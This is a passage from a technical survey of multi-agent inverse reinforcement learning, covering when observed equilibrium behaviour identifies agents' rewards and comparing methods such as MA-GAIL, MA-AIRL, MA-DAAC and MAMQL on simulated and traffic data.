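| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
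| Equilibria without randomising | both Stag; both Hare | both Stag | both Stag; either player alone choosing Hare |

The original game and the two alternatives all fit the recording perfectly. In the first alternative, Stag is better whatever the other player does, so there is no coordination problem. In the second, the players can settle on different actions, which is impossible in the original game.

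The second alternative depends on a tie, because both options give a payoff of exactly 2 against a partner who chooses Stag. If Hare gave 1.9 there, Stag would be strictly better in every case and the extra equilibria would not exist. An analyst who assumes that players strictly prefer what they do can therefore rule out the second alternative, but not the first.

The differences matter when a partner changes. Suppose player 2 is replaced by someone who always chooses Hare. In the stag hunt, player 1 should switch to Hare, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Under either alternative, player 1 should stay with Stag. Similarly, if car A always yields in the recordings, they contain no evidence of what car B would do if A did not yield. An automated car may well need to predict that case most.

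Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if it supports all the equilibria of the true game. This definition would exclude both alternatives, but it requires the analyst to know equilibria that nobody played. They point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games.

### What noisy choices add

If players sometimes choose the worse action, how often they choose each action gives information about payoffs that perfect play would not. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt in the table. Player 1 has a rationality parameter of λ = 0.5 and player 2 has λ = 1. In the resulting quantal response equilibrium, player 1 chooses Stag about 78 per cent of the time and player 2 about 89 per cent.

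Let u be the advantage of Stag over Hare against a partner who chooses Stag, and v the advantage of Hare over Stag against a partner who chooses Hare. Suppose the analyst knows both values of λ and knows that the game is symmetric. Dividing the log-odds of each player's choice by that player's λ gives

0.89u − 0.11v = 2.58 for player 1, and

0.78u − 0.22v = 2.14 for player 2.

The solution is u ≈ 3 and v ≈ 1, which matches the true game and excludes both alternatives. The four payoffs themselves remain unknown because only these differences affect the choices.

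The calculation works because player 1's partner chooses Stag 89 per cent of the time and player 2's partner 78 per cent, so the two equations weight u and v differently. If both players had the same λ and behaved alike, the equations would be identical and the analyst could not separate u from v. Even here the equations are similar, so small errors in the estimated frequencies change the results a great deal. If the estimate of player 1's frequency were one percentage point too high, the analyst would get u ≈ 3.3 and v ≈ 2.3, and this v is more than twice the true value. Errors of that size are common with 1,700 observations.

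Noisy behaviour generally determines an agent's reward only as an average over the other agents' actions. In a two-player game with five actions per player, a player's policy in one state contains four independent numbers, but its reward there has 25 entries, one for each pair of actions, so collecting more data cannot determine them all.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out how much structure payoffs must have for behaviour to determine them in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, their noisy policies give m + n − 2 equations for a payoff table with mn entries. With five actions each, that is eight equations for 25 entries. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the weights are unique if and only if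 d of the equations are independent, so a single five-action game can determine at most eight weights.

When the rank condition holds, the squared error of the estimated payoff table shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed action pairs. The bound on this error grows with m² + n², so large action sets need much more data. When the condition fails, the method computes a region of weights that contains the whole feasible set and converges to it. In a Markov game, each state adds its own equations for the same weights, which makes the rank condition easier to satisfy. These results assume that the analyst knows the rationality parameter.

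Freihaut and Ramponi say that noisy choice makes the equilibrium unique, which is true of the zero-sum games that Liao and colleagues study. It may not be true in other games, such as traffic, where both drivers lose in a crash. The review *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) explains that the quantal response equilibria recover the game's Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, so a game with several Nash equilibria can also have several quantal response equilibria when the noise is small. The stag hunt worked through earlier had three at λ = 5.

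When a game has several equilibria, an analyst can still infer preferences from the behaviour of a group that stays at one of them, because the same equations hold at each. Pooling recordings from groups at different equilibria can lead to errors. If half the groups nearly always choose Stag and half nearly always choose Hare, the pooled frequency of each choice is about 50 per cent, and an analyst who treats this as one equilibrium will wrongly conclude that the players are indifferent.

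### How much data the feasible set requires

The results so far mostly assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many observed action pairs the analyst needs to estimate the feasible set when two players, each with n actions, play a Nash equilibrium. The error ε is the largest distance from any point in either set, true or estimated, to the nearest point in the other.

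If agents play an exact equilibrium, no finite number of observations is enough in the worst case to determine their feasible set, the set of preferences consistent with their behaviour. Suppose a driver always yields in a certain situation. Yielding must then be at least as good for them as pushing in, and may be much better. If the driver instead pushes in once in a million encounters, the two options must be equally good, since otherwise nobody would choose both. A realistic recording cannot distinguish these two drivers, yet their feasible sets are very different.

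One solution is to assume that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability, π_min. The number of observations then needs to be of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The first term is what it takes to see every action that the players use. For an action with probability 0.01 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, it comes to about 458 observations. The second term is the cost of estimating the frequencies.

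The other solution is to assume that players are within α of their best possible payoff. For small ε, the number of observations needed is then of the order of (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so α = 0.01 requires ten times as many as α = 0.1. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates, up to constant and logarithmic factors. More observations locate the boundary of the true feasible set more accurately, but they do not make the set smaller.

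Markov games need more data because the analyst must also learn how actions change the state. Freihaut and Ramponi prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed by a learner that can sample any state and joint action at will, which someone with only recordings of traffic cannot do. The bound grows with the number of joint actions. With five actions per car, two cars have 25 joint actions and five cars have 3,125. Under noisy choice, the bound also grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action, so halving Δ multiplies it by 16.

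Because different equilibria can give an agent different values, they also measure error with the Nash imitation gap. This is the most that any agent could gain, under the true rewards, if it alone departed from the behaviour that the inferred rewards imply. A gap of zero means that this behaviour is an equilibrium under the true rewards, though not necessarily the one recorded.

### Changing the world and changing the others

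Many different preferences can explain the behaviour seen in one equilibrium, so analysts look for several recordings of the same agents under different conditions. The economists Liu and Lin (2026) show in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that two kinds of variation help in different ways and cannot replace each other. Their example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market where a rival may also be active, but the same analysis applies to a driver among other drivers.

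Their game has M states. The agent of interest has A actions, and its rivals have B combinations of actions. The agent's payoff u(x, a, b) depends on the state x, its own action a and the rivals' actions b, so the analyst must find MAB numbers. The agent chooses noisily in a known way, and the analyst knows the discount factor β. Each recording has one rival policy and one transition regime, which is a law for how actions change the state. Liu and Lin assume that the payoffs stay the same across recordings. Choice probabilities then give the differences in value between the agent's actions. These differences are linear in u, so identification depends on the rank of a system of linear equations.

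Changing the transition regime deals with shaping. For any function h of the state, adding

h(x) − β Σ P(x′ | x, a, b) h(x′)

to the payoffs, with the sum running over next states x′, has no effect on choices under the transition law P. It also has no effect when the rivals change their policy, because the formula accounts for every combination of their actions. If u is unrestricted, no number of rival policies under one transition law can therefore remove these M dimensions of ambiguity. At least two transition regimes are necessary.

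Changing the rivals' policy can distinguish payoffs that have the same average under the original policy. If a rival merges half the time, a payoff that is 1 higher when it merges and 1 lower when it doesn't has the same average as one that ignores the rival. The averages differ once the rival merges more or less often. Changing only the transition dynamics may not reveal the difference, because the rival still merges half the time.

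A count of equations gives the number of rival policies needed. Suppose a change adds h_x(b) to the payoff in state x, whatever the agent itself does. The change is invisible if, under each observed rival policy, its average is the same in every state, because it then acts like a constant. With E rival policies, there are MB numbers h_x(b) and E unknown averages, linked by ME equations. At least MB − (M − 1)E dimensions remain hidden. One of them is the overall constant, which no choice data can reveal, so E must be at least

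⌈(MB − 1) / (M − 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For one rival with two actions, the answer is three policies, however many states there are. Liu and Lin prove that two suitable transition regimes and this number of suitable rival policies are also enough.

Their smallest example has two states, two own actions, two rival actions and a discount factor of 0.9. There are eight payoffs, so identifying them up to a constant requires equations of rank 7. Each combination of a transition regime and a rival policy gives two equations, one per state. One regime with three rival policies gives six equations of rank 6, which leaves the constant and one shaping term undetermined. A fourth rival policy would not raise the rank. Adding a second regime with the same three policies gives twelve equations of rank 7, which determine everything except the constant.

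Behaviour that is still changing can also supply variation. *DIML* models agents who are learning to respond to one another, so each agent faces a series of different policies within one recording. It proves that, under a logit model of choice, differences in payoff are identifiable from such data if there is enough variation. Experienced drivers on a familiar road probably provide less variation than people in a new situation.

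### Identified but badly measured

A rank condition either holds or fails, which doesn't show how close it is to failing. Three rival policies that merge with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy it, but telling their effects apart would take a vast amount of data. The same problem arose in the stag hunt calculation, where an error of one percentage point led to a large error in v because two equations were similar.

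Liu and Lin give a limit on how precisely payoffs can be inferred from behaviour. Let η be the distance of the observed rival policies from a common baseline. If rivals affect the payoff separately, the weakest signal about the payoff is at most proportional to η. If the payoff also depends on what two rivals do together, the limit is proportional to η², because the rivals choose independently given the state and the probability of a joint action is therefore a product. For example, if two rivals' merging probabilities each change by 0.1, the part of the change in their joint probability that is specific to the pair is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. More transition regimes cannot remove this limit.

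The data needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the signal. Reducing η tenfold requires about 100 times as much data for separate effects and 10,000 times as much for pairwise effects. The table applies Liu and Lin's formulas to five rivals with two actions each, assuming two transition regimes and at least 32 states.

| How the rivals may affect the payoff | Rival policies needed | Limit on the weakest signal |
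|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | does not shrink with η |
| In proportion to how many of them act | 3 | η |
| Separately, with a different effect for each | 7 | η |
| Separately and in pairs | 17 | η² |
| Without restriction | 33 | η⁵ |

A simpler reward therefore needs fewer rival policies and often gives a stronger signal. When the rivals' actions affect the payoff in fewer than B independent ways, one transition regime can also be enough, although it may take more rival policies. However, the restriction has to be true. If drivers care about being boxed in by two cars at once, a model with a separate effect for each car will attribute that concern to something else.

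In Liu and Lin's simulations with one rival, the confidence interval for a rival-dependent payoff was twice as wide as for a rival-independent payoff when η was 0.6, and 25 times as wide when η was 0.05. With two rivals and η near 0.09, the interval for the rivals' joint effect was 3,756 times as wide.

Liu and Lin also apply the analysis to American Airlines and its rival Southwest, using US data from 2016 to 2019. They ask what one could learn about how Southwest's presence on a route affects American's payoff from serving it. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes. Liu and Lin divide them into six groups by period and distance, hoping that Southwest behaved differently in each. But Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the observations, which leaves little variation in its behaviour.

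The equations had rank 42 for 48 unknown payoffs, so some effects of the rival could in principle be identified. The most precisely estimated effect had a 95 per cent confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide. One logit unit multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7, and American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that span would require roughly 35 times as much information. The data were also consistent with a model in which American ignored Southwest completely.

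Even the observed variation in Southwest's policy was doubtful. Liu and Lin repeated the analysis with five ways of grouping the data, and in three of them the policy differed between groups no more than sampling noise would produce. Long and short routes also differ in other respects, so a difference in Southwest's average behaviour may only reflect a different mix of routes. Such a difference raises the measured η but provides no information about anyone's payoffs. Liu and Lin present the study as a diagnosis of the data and do not estimate Southwest's effect. The study covers only one pair of airlines, but an analyst can make the same check on any data set before fitting a reward, because it requires only the other agents' observed behaviour.

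### Separating altruism from an agent's own rewards

A driver who lets someone in may care about the other driver or may just prefer a gentle pace. Unlike shaping, concern for others can change which action is best. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Selfish players defect, but if each player values the sum of both payoffs, cooperating is best whatever the other does. Someone who sees two people cooperate cannot tell whether they are altruists in this dilemma or selfish people in a game where cooperating is in their own interest.

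Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose to separate the two by observing the same agents with different partners. In a group of n agents, they write agent i's reward as

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (κᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum runs over the other agents. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, and κᵢ is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has κᵢ = 0, an agent with κᵢ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and a negative value means that it wants the others to do badly.

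With only one group, the intrinsic rewards are ambiguous up to shaping even if the analyst knows every κᵢ. A second group helps because new partners behave differently, so the same action by agent i now leads to different next states. Let Tₐ and Tₐ′ be the tables of transition probabilities that agent i faces when it takes action a in the first and second group. Place I − γTₐ and I − γTₐ′ side by side and stack the results for all actions. The condition is that this matrix has rank

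2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. It has 2|S| columns, and the missing 1 is the constant that always cancels. The condition rules out any other change to the reward that shaping could hide in both groups. If the partners behave identically, the two halves of the matrix are equal, the rank is at most |S|, and the condition fails whenever there is more than one state.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups and the condition holds for each of these pairs of groups, the data determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If there is one more agent than a group can hold, three groups can be enough.

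This result is consistent with Liu and Lin's finding that new rival policies cannot remove shaping under a single transition law, because the two results rest on different assumptions about rewards. Liu and Lin allow payoffs to depend in any way on the rivals' actions, while Villin and Dimitrakakis let each intrinsic reward depend only on the state and the agent's own action, which excludes most shaping terms. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Like Freihaut and Ramponi, they treat the noisy equilibrium as unique.

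Villin and Dimitrakakis compared inference from one group of simulated agents with inference from several. They used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions, and scaled the errors so that random guessing would score 1. Their main method first estimates the agents' policies and then favours rewards under which those policies are close to logit responses. Its error on altruism was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one group and the same total amount of data. A second method, which assumes exact quantal response equilibria, had an error of 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, so the benefit of several groups depends on the method. In four-player games, however, they found recovery from a single group extremely difficult.

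In another test, three simulated chefs worked in a kitchen two at a time, and all were indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. With 1,000 trajectories from all three pairs, the error was 0.008 for altruism and 0.016 for intrinsic rewards. When all the trajectories came from one pair, the errors were 0.076 and 0.225. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. These partners worked much better when the rewards were inferred from all three pairs. Rewards inferred from one pair could produce a partner that was meant to help the chef but acted against them.

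### Recordings from a single place

Many traffic recordings come from one junction or one stretch of motorway. The road layout is fixed and the vehicles respond in much the same way, so the data cover roughly one transition regime. If a driver's reward can be any function of the state and everyone's actions, such a data set cannot determine it, however many months it covers.

Variation in the other drivers is also limited. A camera typically records each driver once, for a few seconds, among one set of neighbours, so the analyst has to pool drivers and assume that they share a reward function or differ in some specified way. Rush-hour drivers may behave differently from Sunday drivers, but they may also want different things, in which case comparing the two groups has the same weakness as comparing long and short air routes. If everyone at a junction follows a local custom of letting the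 car on the ramp go first, the recordings hardly show what would happen if someone refused.

Analysts usually respond by restricting the reward to a few preference parameters, such as a desired speed and a weight on distance. Data from one site may then be enough to determine these parameters, but the estimates depend on the restriction, and their precision depends on how much the other drivers' behaviour varies. An analyst who only wants to forecast traffic at the same junction can ignore many of the remaining ambiguities, since rewards that differ only by shaping give the same forecasts there. For forecasts at a different junction, a recording from a second site with a longer ramp may be more useful than another year of data from the first, provided that drivers have the same preferences at both. If drivers also treat each other in much the same way at both sites, the second recording will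 add little information about how they value one another's actions.

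## Learning reward functions from demonstrations by several agents

Many more reward functions fit the same recordings if the reward is a neural network rather than a short list of preference parameters. The reward network a method learns for each agent therefore depends heavily on how training selects among these functions.

Maximum entropy IRL could in principle fit the networks, but its normalising constant is a sum over every possible trajectory. The methods below avoid computing that sum directly. Most of them train a classifier to distinguish recorded from simulated behaviour, and a more recent one learns the long-term value of each action and derives the reward from those values.

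### Why a plain classifier yields no reward

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended adversarial imitation to Markov games. Its method, MA-GAIL, gives every agent a policy network and a classifier called a discriminator. Given a state and an action, the discriminator outputs D, the probability that they came from the demonstrations rather than the agent's current policy. Training alternates between improving the discriminators and improving the policies, which receive a substitute reward that increases with D. *DecompGAIL* (2025), which applies the approach to traffic, gives this reward as −log(1 − D).

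The best possible discriminator outputs

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π),

where p_E is how often the state and action occur in the demonstrations and p_π is how often they occur under the policy. If an action makes up 3 per cent of the demonstrations but only 1 per cent of the policy's behaviour, D is 0.75 and the substitute reward is 1.39. If the percentages are the other way round, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The reward therefore measures what the current policy does too rarely, which changes as the policy improves. Once the two frequencies agree everywhere, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every action. A new policy trained on that reward would have nothing to learn from.

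Song and colleagues derived MA-GAIL from the Nash equilibrium. They looked for rewards under which each expert does better than any replacement would if the other experts kept their policies. Strictly, this means testing each learned policy alongside the real experts. But recorded experts can't react to a new policy, so in practice all the learned policies act together in a simulator. The derivation also assumes that the learned rewards have only one equilibrium.

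### Agents who revise their choices in turn

MA-AIRL, the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps the adversarial training but learns a reward that remains informative when training ends. Its solution concept is the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), which defines the agents' choice probabilities by a procedure, whereas a quantal response equilibrium defines them only as the solution to a set of equations that may have several solutions.

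In a game with a single move, the procedure starts from any joint action. Agent 1 redraws its action with probability proportional to exp(λr₁), taking the others' current actions as given. Agent 2 then does the same, and so on in rotation. Each joint action depends only on the one before, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Every action always has a positive probability, so the chain converges to a single distribution over joint actions, called the LSBRE, wherever it starts.

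In the stag hunt worked through earlier, Stag pays 4 if both players choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always pays 3. At λ = 1, a player chooses Stag with probability 0.73 if the other is currently playing Stag, and 0.05 if the other is playing Hare. In the resting distribution, both choose Hare 81 per cent of the time, both choose Stag 11 per cent of the time, and their choices differ the remaining 8 per cent. In the quantal response equilibrium at the same λ, both choose Stag only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Players coordinate on Stag more often in an LSBRE because each responds to the other's current choice rather than to an average over the other's choices.

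At λ = 5, the stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria but only one LSBRE, in which both players choose Hare more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Having only one equilibrium makes the likelihood of a recording well defined, but the model assigns almost no probability to a pair who have settled on Stag.

For a Markov game, one works backwards from the last step, where each agent's value for an action is just its reward and the chain gives the joint policy. At the step before, the value also includes the expected later rewards and an entropy bonus for keeping later choices spread out, and a new chain gives the joint policy for that step.

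When all agents share one reward function, the stationary distribution reproduces each agent's choice rule exactly. In other games, the agents' rules may be incompatible with any single joint distribution, so the match is only approximate. Yu and colleagues cite work on similar models in which the mismatch is small if the rules come from a large enough data set.

### One likelihood term per agent

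To fit the rewards, one would like to maximise the probability of the recorded joint actions, but the resting distribution has no general formula. Yu and colleagues replace it with a product of simpler probabilities, called a pseudolikelihood:

π(a₁, …, a_N | s) → π₁(a₁ | a₋₁, s) × … × π_N(a_N | a₋N, s).

Each factor is the probability of one agent's action given the others' actions, and computing it only requires a sum over that agent's own actions. The product of these factors differs from the joint probability. When two players both choose Stag at λ = 1, the product is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53, while the joint probability is 0.11. But with enough data, maximising either one leads to the same parameters. In a one-move game, the gradient of the pseudolikelihood adds up differences between the true and modelled conditional probabilities, so it is zero at the true rewards. It is also zero at any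 other rewards that give the same conditional probabilities, so the rewards remain ambiguous.

This step also depends on the agents responding to one another's current actions. Suppose two people play the stag hunt, each independently choosing Stag 90 per cent of the time. Each then chooses Stag equally often whatever the other does. An analyst who assumes an LSBRE would conclude that Stag is better by 2.2/λ whatever the partner does, and so that the game involves no coordination. In fact, the payoff from Stag is 1 higher than the payoff from Hare if the partner chooses Stag, and 3 lower if the partner chooses Hare.

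For whole trajectories, Yu and colleagues show that the maximum entropy formula gives each agent's conditional policy when the other agents' behaviour is held fixed. Fitting the rewards therefore again requires the normalising constant, which they estimate by sampling. They draw trajectories from a policy q and weight them to correct for q producing some more often than others. This works well only if q resembles the distribution that the reward implies, so they train q and the reward together.

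### A classifier with a reward inside it

In MA-AIRL, the discriminator for agent i has a fixed form:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)).

The network learns only f and takes the policy's own probability q as a known input. The policy then maximises log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log q. This objective favours high values of f while keeping the policy's choices spread out.

At the end of ideal training, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in MA-GAIL. But here D = 0.5 means that exp(f) = q, and q matches the expert, so f is the log of the expert's action probability. If the expert accelerates with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2, f is −0.22 for accelerating and −1.61 for braking. With λ set to 1, the gap of 1.39 measures how much better accelerating is for this expert.

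That gap counts everything that follows from the action, not just its immediate reward. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues borrow a device from single-agent work by Justin Fu and colleagues and write

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g estimates the reward, and h can absorb a shaping term. Under suitable assumptions, g and h recover the true reward and value functions up to a constant. However, when g can depend on the action, the formula does not guarantee this division, because setting h to zero and g to log q fits the data just as well.

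One remedy in single-agent work is to give g only the state as input. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, explain why this can fail with several agents. In one of their tasks, a speaker sees which landmark is the target and sends messages to a listener, who moves. The speaker's own observation never changes during an episode, so if its discriminator takes only that observation as input, and not the speaker's actions, it cannot distinguish a useful message from a useless one.

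The full training loop repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies together in a simulator and store the trajectories.
2. Draw states and actions from these trajectories and from the demonstrations.
3. For each agent, adjust g and h so that its discriminator separates the two sets better.
4. For each agent, improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with g or log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

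The loop needs a simulator in which new behaviour has realistic consequences, but it doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities. An agent's reward may depend on everyone's actions in the derivation, but for the experiments Yu and colleagues used a decentralised version, in which each discriminator takes only the state and its own agent's action as input.

### The first results

The 2019 tests used simple simulated worlds where agents are particles on a plane. Yu and colleagues trained expert policies on known rewards and recorded 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. To save time, both methods started from policies trained by behaviour cloning.

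In cooperative navigation, where three agents try to cover three landmarks, the experts' average return was −43.2 and random actions gave −391.3. MA-AIRL reached −47.5 and MA-GAIL −52.8, so both closed at least 97 per cent of the gap between random and expert behaviour. In a communication task, both came within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. In a competitive task, one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to keep it away. The agent's return was −6.8 against an expert adversary, −6.9 against one trained by MA-GAIL and −7.4 against one trained by MA-AIRL, so the MA-AIRL adversary obstructed the agent more than the expert did.

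The methods differed more in the rewards they learned. The table gives Yu and colleagues' figures for the correlation between each learned reward and the true one. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings.

| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
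| Cooperative communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Competitive keep-away, average of both agents | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

In cooperative navigation, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high during training, while MA-GAIL's started high and fell sharply, as one would expect of a discriminator whose output approaches 0.5.

### What a correlation can miss

The correlation between a learned reward and the true one is rightly unaffected by the reward's scale or an added constant, but it is affected by shaping, which does not change the optimal behaviour either. Suppose a learned reward equals the true one plus an uncorrelated shaping term with twice the standard deviation across steps. The correlation over single steps is then only 0.45.

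A learned reward can also correlate highly with the true reward and still contain a serious error. For example, a driver's true reward might combine a progress term, with a standard deviation of 1, and a penalty of 5 for a collision. If one step in a thousand involves a collision, unrelated to progress, a learned reward that leaves out the penalty still has a correlation of about 0.99 with the true reward. Policies trained on the two rewards could drive very differently.

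Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the reported correlations in their own implementation, possibly because the implementations differed. They also found that some learned rewards had a low correlation with the true reward but still led new policies to behave like the experts. So a high correlation is not necessary for a reward to produce the right behaviour, and the collision example shows that it isn't sufficient either.

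### Training a new policy on the learned reward

A more direct test is to discard the policy that emerged during training and train a new one from scratch on the learned reward. Jeon and colleagues did this and found that a method can imitate experts closely yet learn a reward that is poor for training new policies. In cooperative navigation with 200 demonstrations, their experts scored −77.1 and random agents −178.6. MA-AIRL with a centralised discriminator, which takes in information from all agents, produced policies that scored −78.4, but new policies trained on its reward scored −208.9, worse than random. With decentralised discriminators, the original policies scored −78.8 and the new ones −70.6.

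The new policies in the decentralised case did better than the experts. This may mean that the reward captured the task and not just the experts' habits, but the experts and the new policies were also trained with different algorithms, which could explain the improvement.

Jeon and colleagues mainly wanted to handle more agents. Earlier methods used a critic, a network that estimates how good an action will turn out to be, whose input grew with each additional agent's observation and action. Jeon and colleagues' method, MA-DAAC, uses a critic with attention. For each agent, the critic computes a weight for every other agent from what the two observe and do, then uses these weights to sum the others' information. All agents share this part of the network, so the number of parameters grows only linearly with the number of agents. The method also reuses old simulated trajectories instead of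 discarding them after each update.

The test used up to 16 agents. Half were stationary towers that knew the destinations, and half were rovers that had to use the towers' messages to find those destinations. The table gives scores with 16 agents and decentralised discriminators. In this setting, experts scored 123.9 and random agents scored −7.0.

| Method | Imitating policy, 50 demonstrations | New policy, 50 demonstrations | Imitating policy, 200 demonstrations | New policy, 200 demonstrations |
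|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL | 41.0 | 21.0 | 104.9 | 58.0 |
| MA-AIRL | 47.5 | 53.8 | 108.5 | 84.5 |
| MA-DAAC | 82.2 | 77.3 | 113.1 | 106.9 |

With 200 demonstrations, all three methods imitated almost equally well, but MA-GAIL's discriminator was a much poorer reward for training a new policy. MA-DAAC may have had some advantage here because it used the same learning algorithm as the experts and the new policies. Centralised discriminators did badly on this task, and new policies trained with the best of them scored under 3 with 16 agents.

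The new policies learned in the same environment as the old ones, with partners trained alongside them. These scores therefore don't show whether the rewards would still work on a different road layout or among partners who behave differently.

### Drivers who differ

Separate networks for each agent are impractical for traffic, where the agents are strangers and their number changes. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) train one reward network for all agents and give it an extra input z that varies between them. The reward is r(s, a | z), so two drivers with different values of z can want different things in the same situation.

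The data do not include z, so a second network estimates it from the agent's trajectory. The discriminator has the same form as in MA-AIRL, except that the reward and the policy both depend on z. Training also uses two further terms. One keeps the distribution of estimated z values close to normal. The other penalises the policy if it cannot reproduce a trajectory from the z estimated for that trajectory, because otherwise the policy could ignore z.

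Unlike the particle experiments, this one used recordings of real people. On highD, a set of vehicle trajectories from German motorways, adding z reduced the average distance between simulated and recorded positions from 5.03 to 4.93 metres, or 2 per cent. For aircraft near airports, it fell from 670 to 596 metres, or 11 per cent. The improvement may have been smaller for cars because the drivers' preferences differed little, or because a few seconds of motorway driving did not reveal the differences. Gruver and colleagues had no true reward to compare against, so they plotted the learned reward around a car. The pattern fits an intention to change lanes, which makes the learned reward plausible but doesn't rule out others.

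### Working back from values

Adversarial training can be unstable because each network learns from another that keeps changing. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* presents MAMQL, a method that needs no discriminator. For each agent, it learns one function, Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), which is the long-term value of the agent's own action averaged over what the others are likely to do. The agent's policy is computed from Q̄ᵢ by the logit rule, so the policy doesn't need a separate network.

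The reward also follows from Q̄. With λ = 1, the value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q̄(s, a), and the reward, averaged over the others' actions, is

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)].

The immediate reward is the total value minus the future value. Training raises R̄ for the state-action pairs in the demonstrations and lowers the value of the agents' behaviour overall. A penalty for extreme rewards keeps them finite.

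The last step fits a full reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) whose average over the other agents' actions equals R̄. As with the noisy choices described earlier, there are too few equations to determine the reward. In the method's driving test, four cars each choose between slowing down, holding their speed and speeding up, so each car's reward has 3⁴ = 81 entries per state, but R̄ supplies only three equations. Regularisation and the network's inductive biases must determine the rest.

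The experiments used simulated experts in three environments. In Gems, two agents collect gems, some of which they can only collect together. Overcooked is a cooperative cooking game. The driving test is a four-way junction where each car gains 2 for arriving and loses 4 for colliding. The table gives average returns. The third row gives results for a simpler multi-agent extension of the same single-agent method, IQ-Learn.

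| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, multi-agent | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL needed between 4,000 and 13,000 episodes to converge, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. MA-AIRL did worse than behaviour cloning in two of the three environments, and its results were far worse than those originally reported for it on particle tasks. These tasks are harder, but adversarial methods are also sensitive to their settings, so MA-AIRL may be capable of better results than a competing paper's implementation achieved.

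The paper measures reward recovery by the mean squared difference between true and learned rewards, and reports an improvement of 3 to 300 times over the baselines. This measure penalises harmless differences in scale or an added constant, which a correlation would ignore.

### Learning while taking part

All these methods learn from existing recordings. An automated car, however, affects the people it is trying to understand, and it has to act before it has finished learning. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat this as two nested problems. The learner knows its own reward but not the expert's, and the two rewards need not be the same or opposite.

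The inner problem is to infer the expert's reward. The learner acts, records the expert's responses, and fits a reward model to them by maximum likelihood. As in maximum entropy IRL, the gradient compares the behaviour predicted by the model with the expert's actual behaviour. The outer problem is to choose the learner's behaviour. A second set of parameters, θ_l, defines a stand-in for the learner's reward. The two reward models define a Markov game, whose solution gives a policy for each agent. The learner adjusts θ_l to maximise its true reward under this solution.

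The gradient is hard to compute because changing θ_l changes the learner's behaviour, which changes the expert's responses and so the inferred reward. Computing it exactly requires second derivatives, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the trajectory length. BISIRL instead shifts all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and estimates the gradient from the difference between the two results. The computation then grows only in proportion to the length. Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer problem shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K after K rounds. The learner's behaviour therefore approaches a point where small changes don't help, but the proof doesn't show that the inferred reward approaches the true one.

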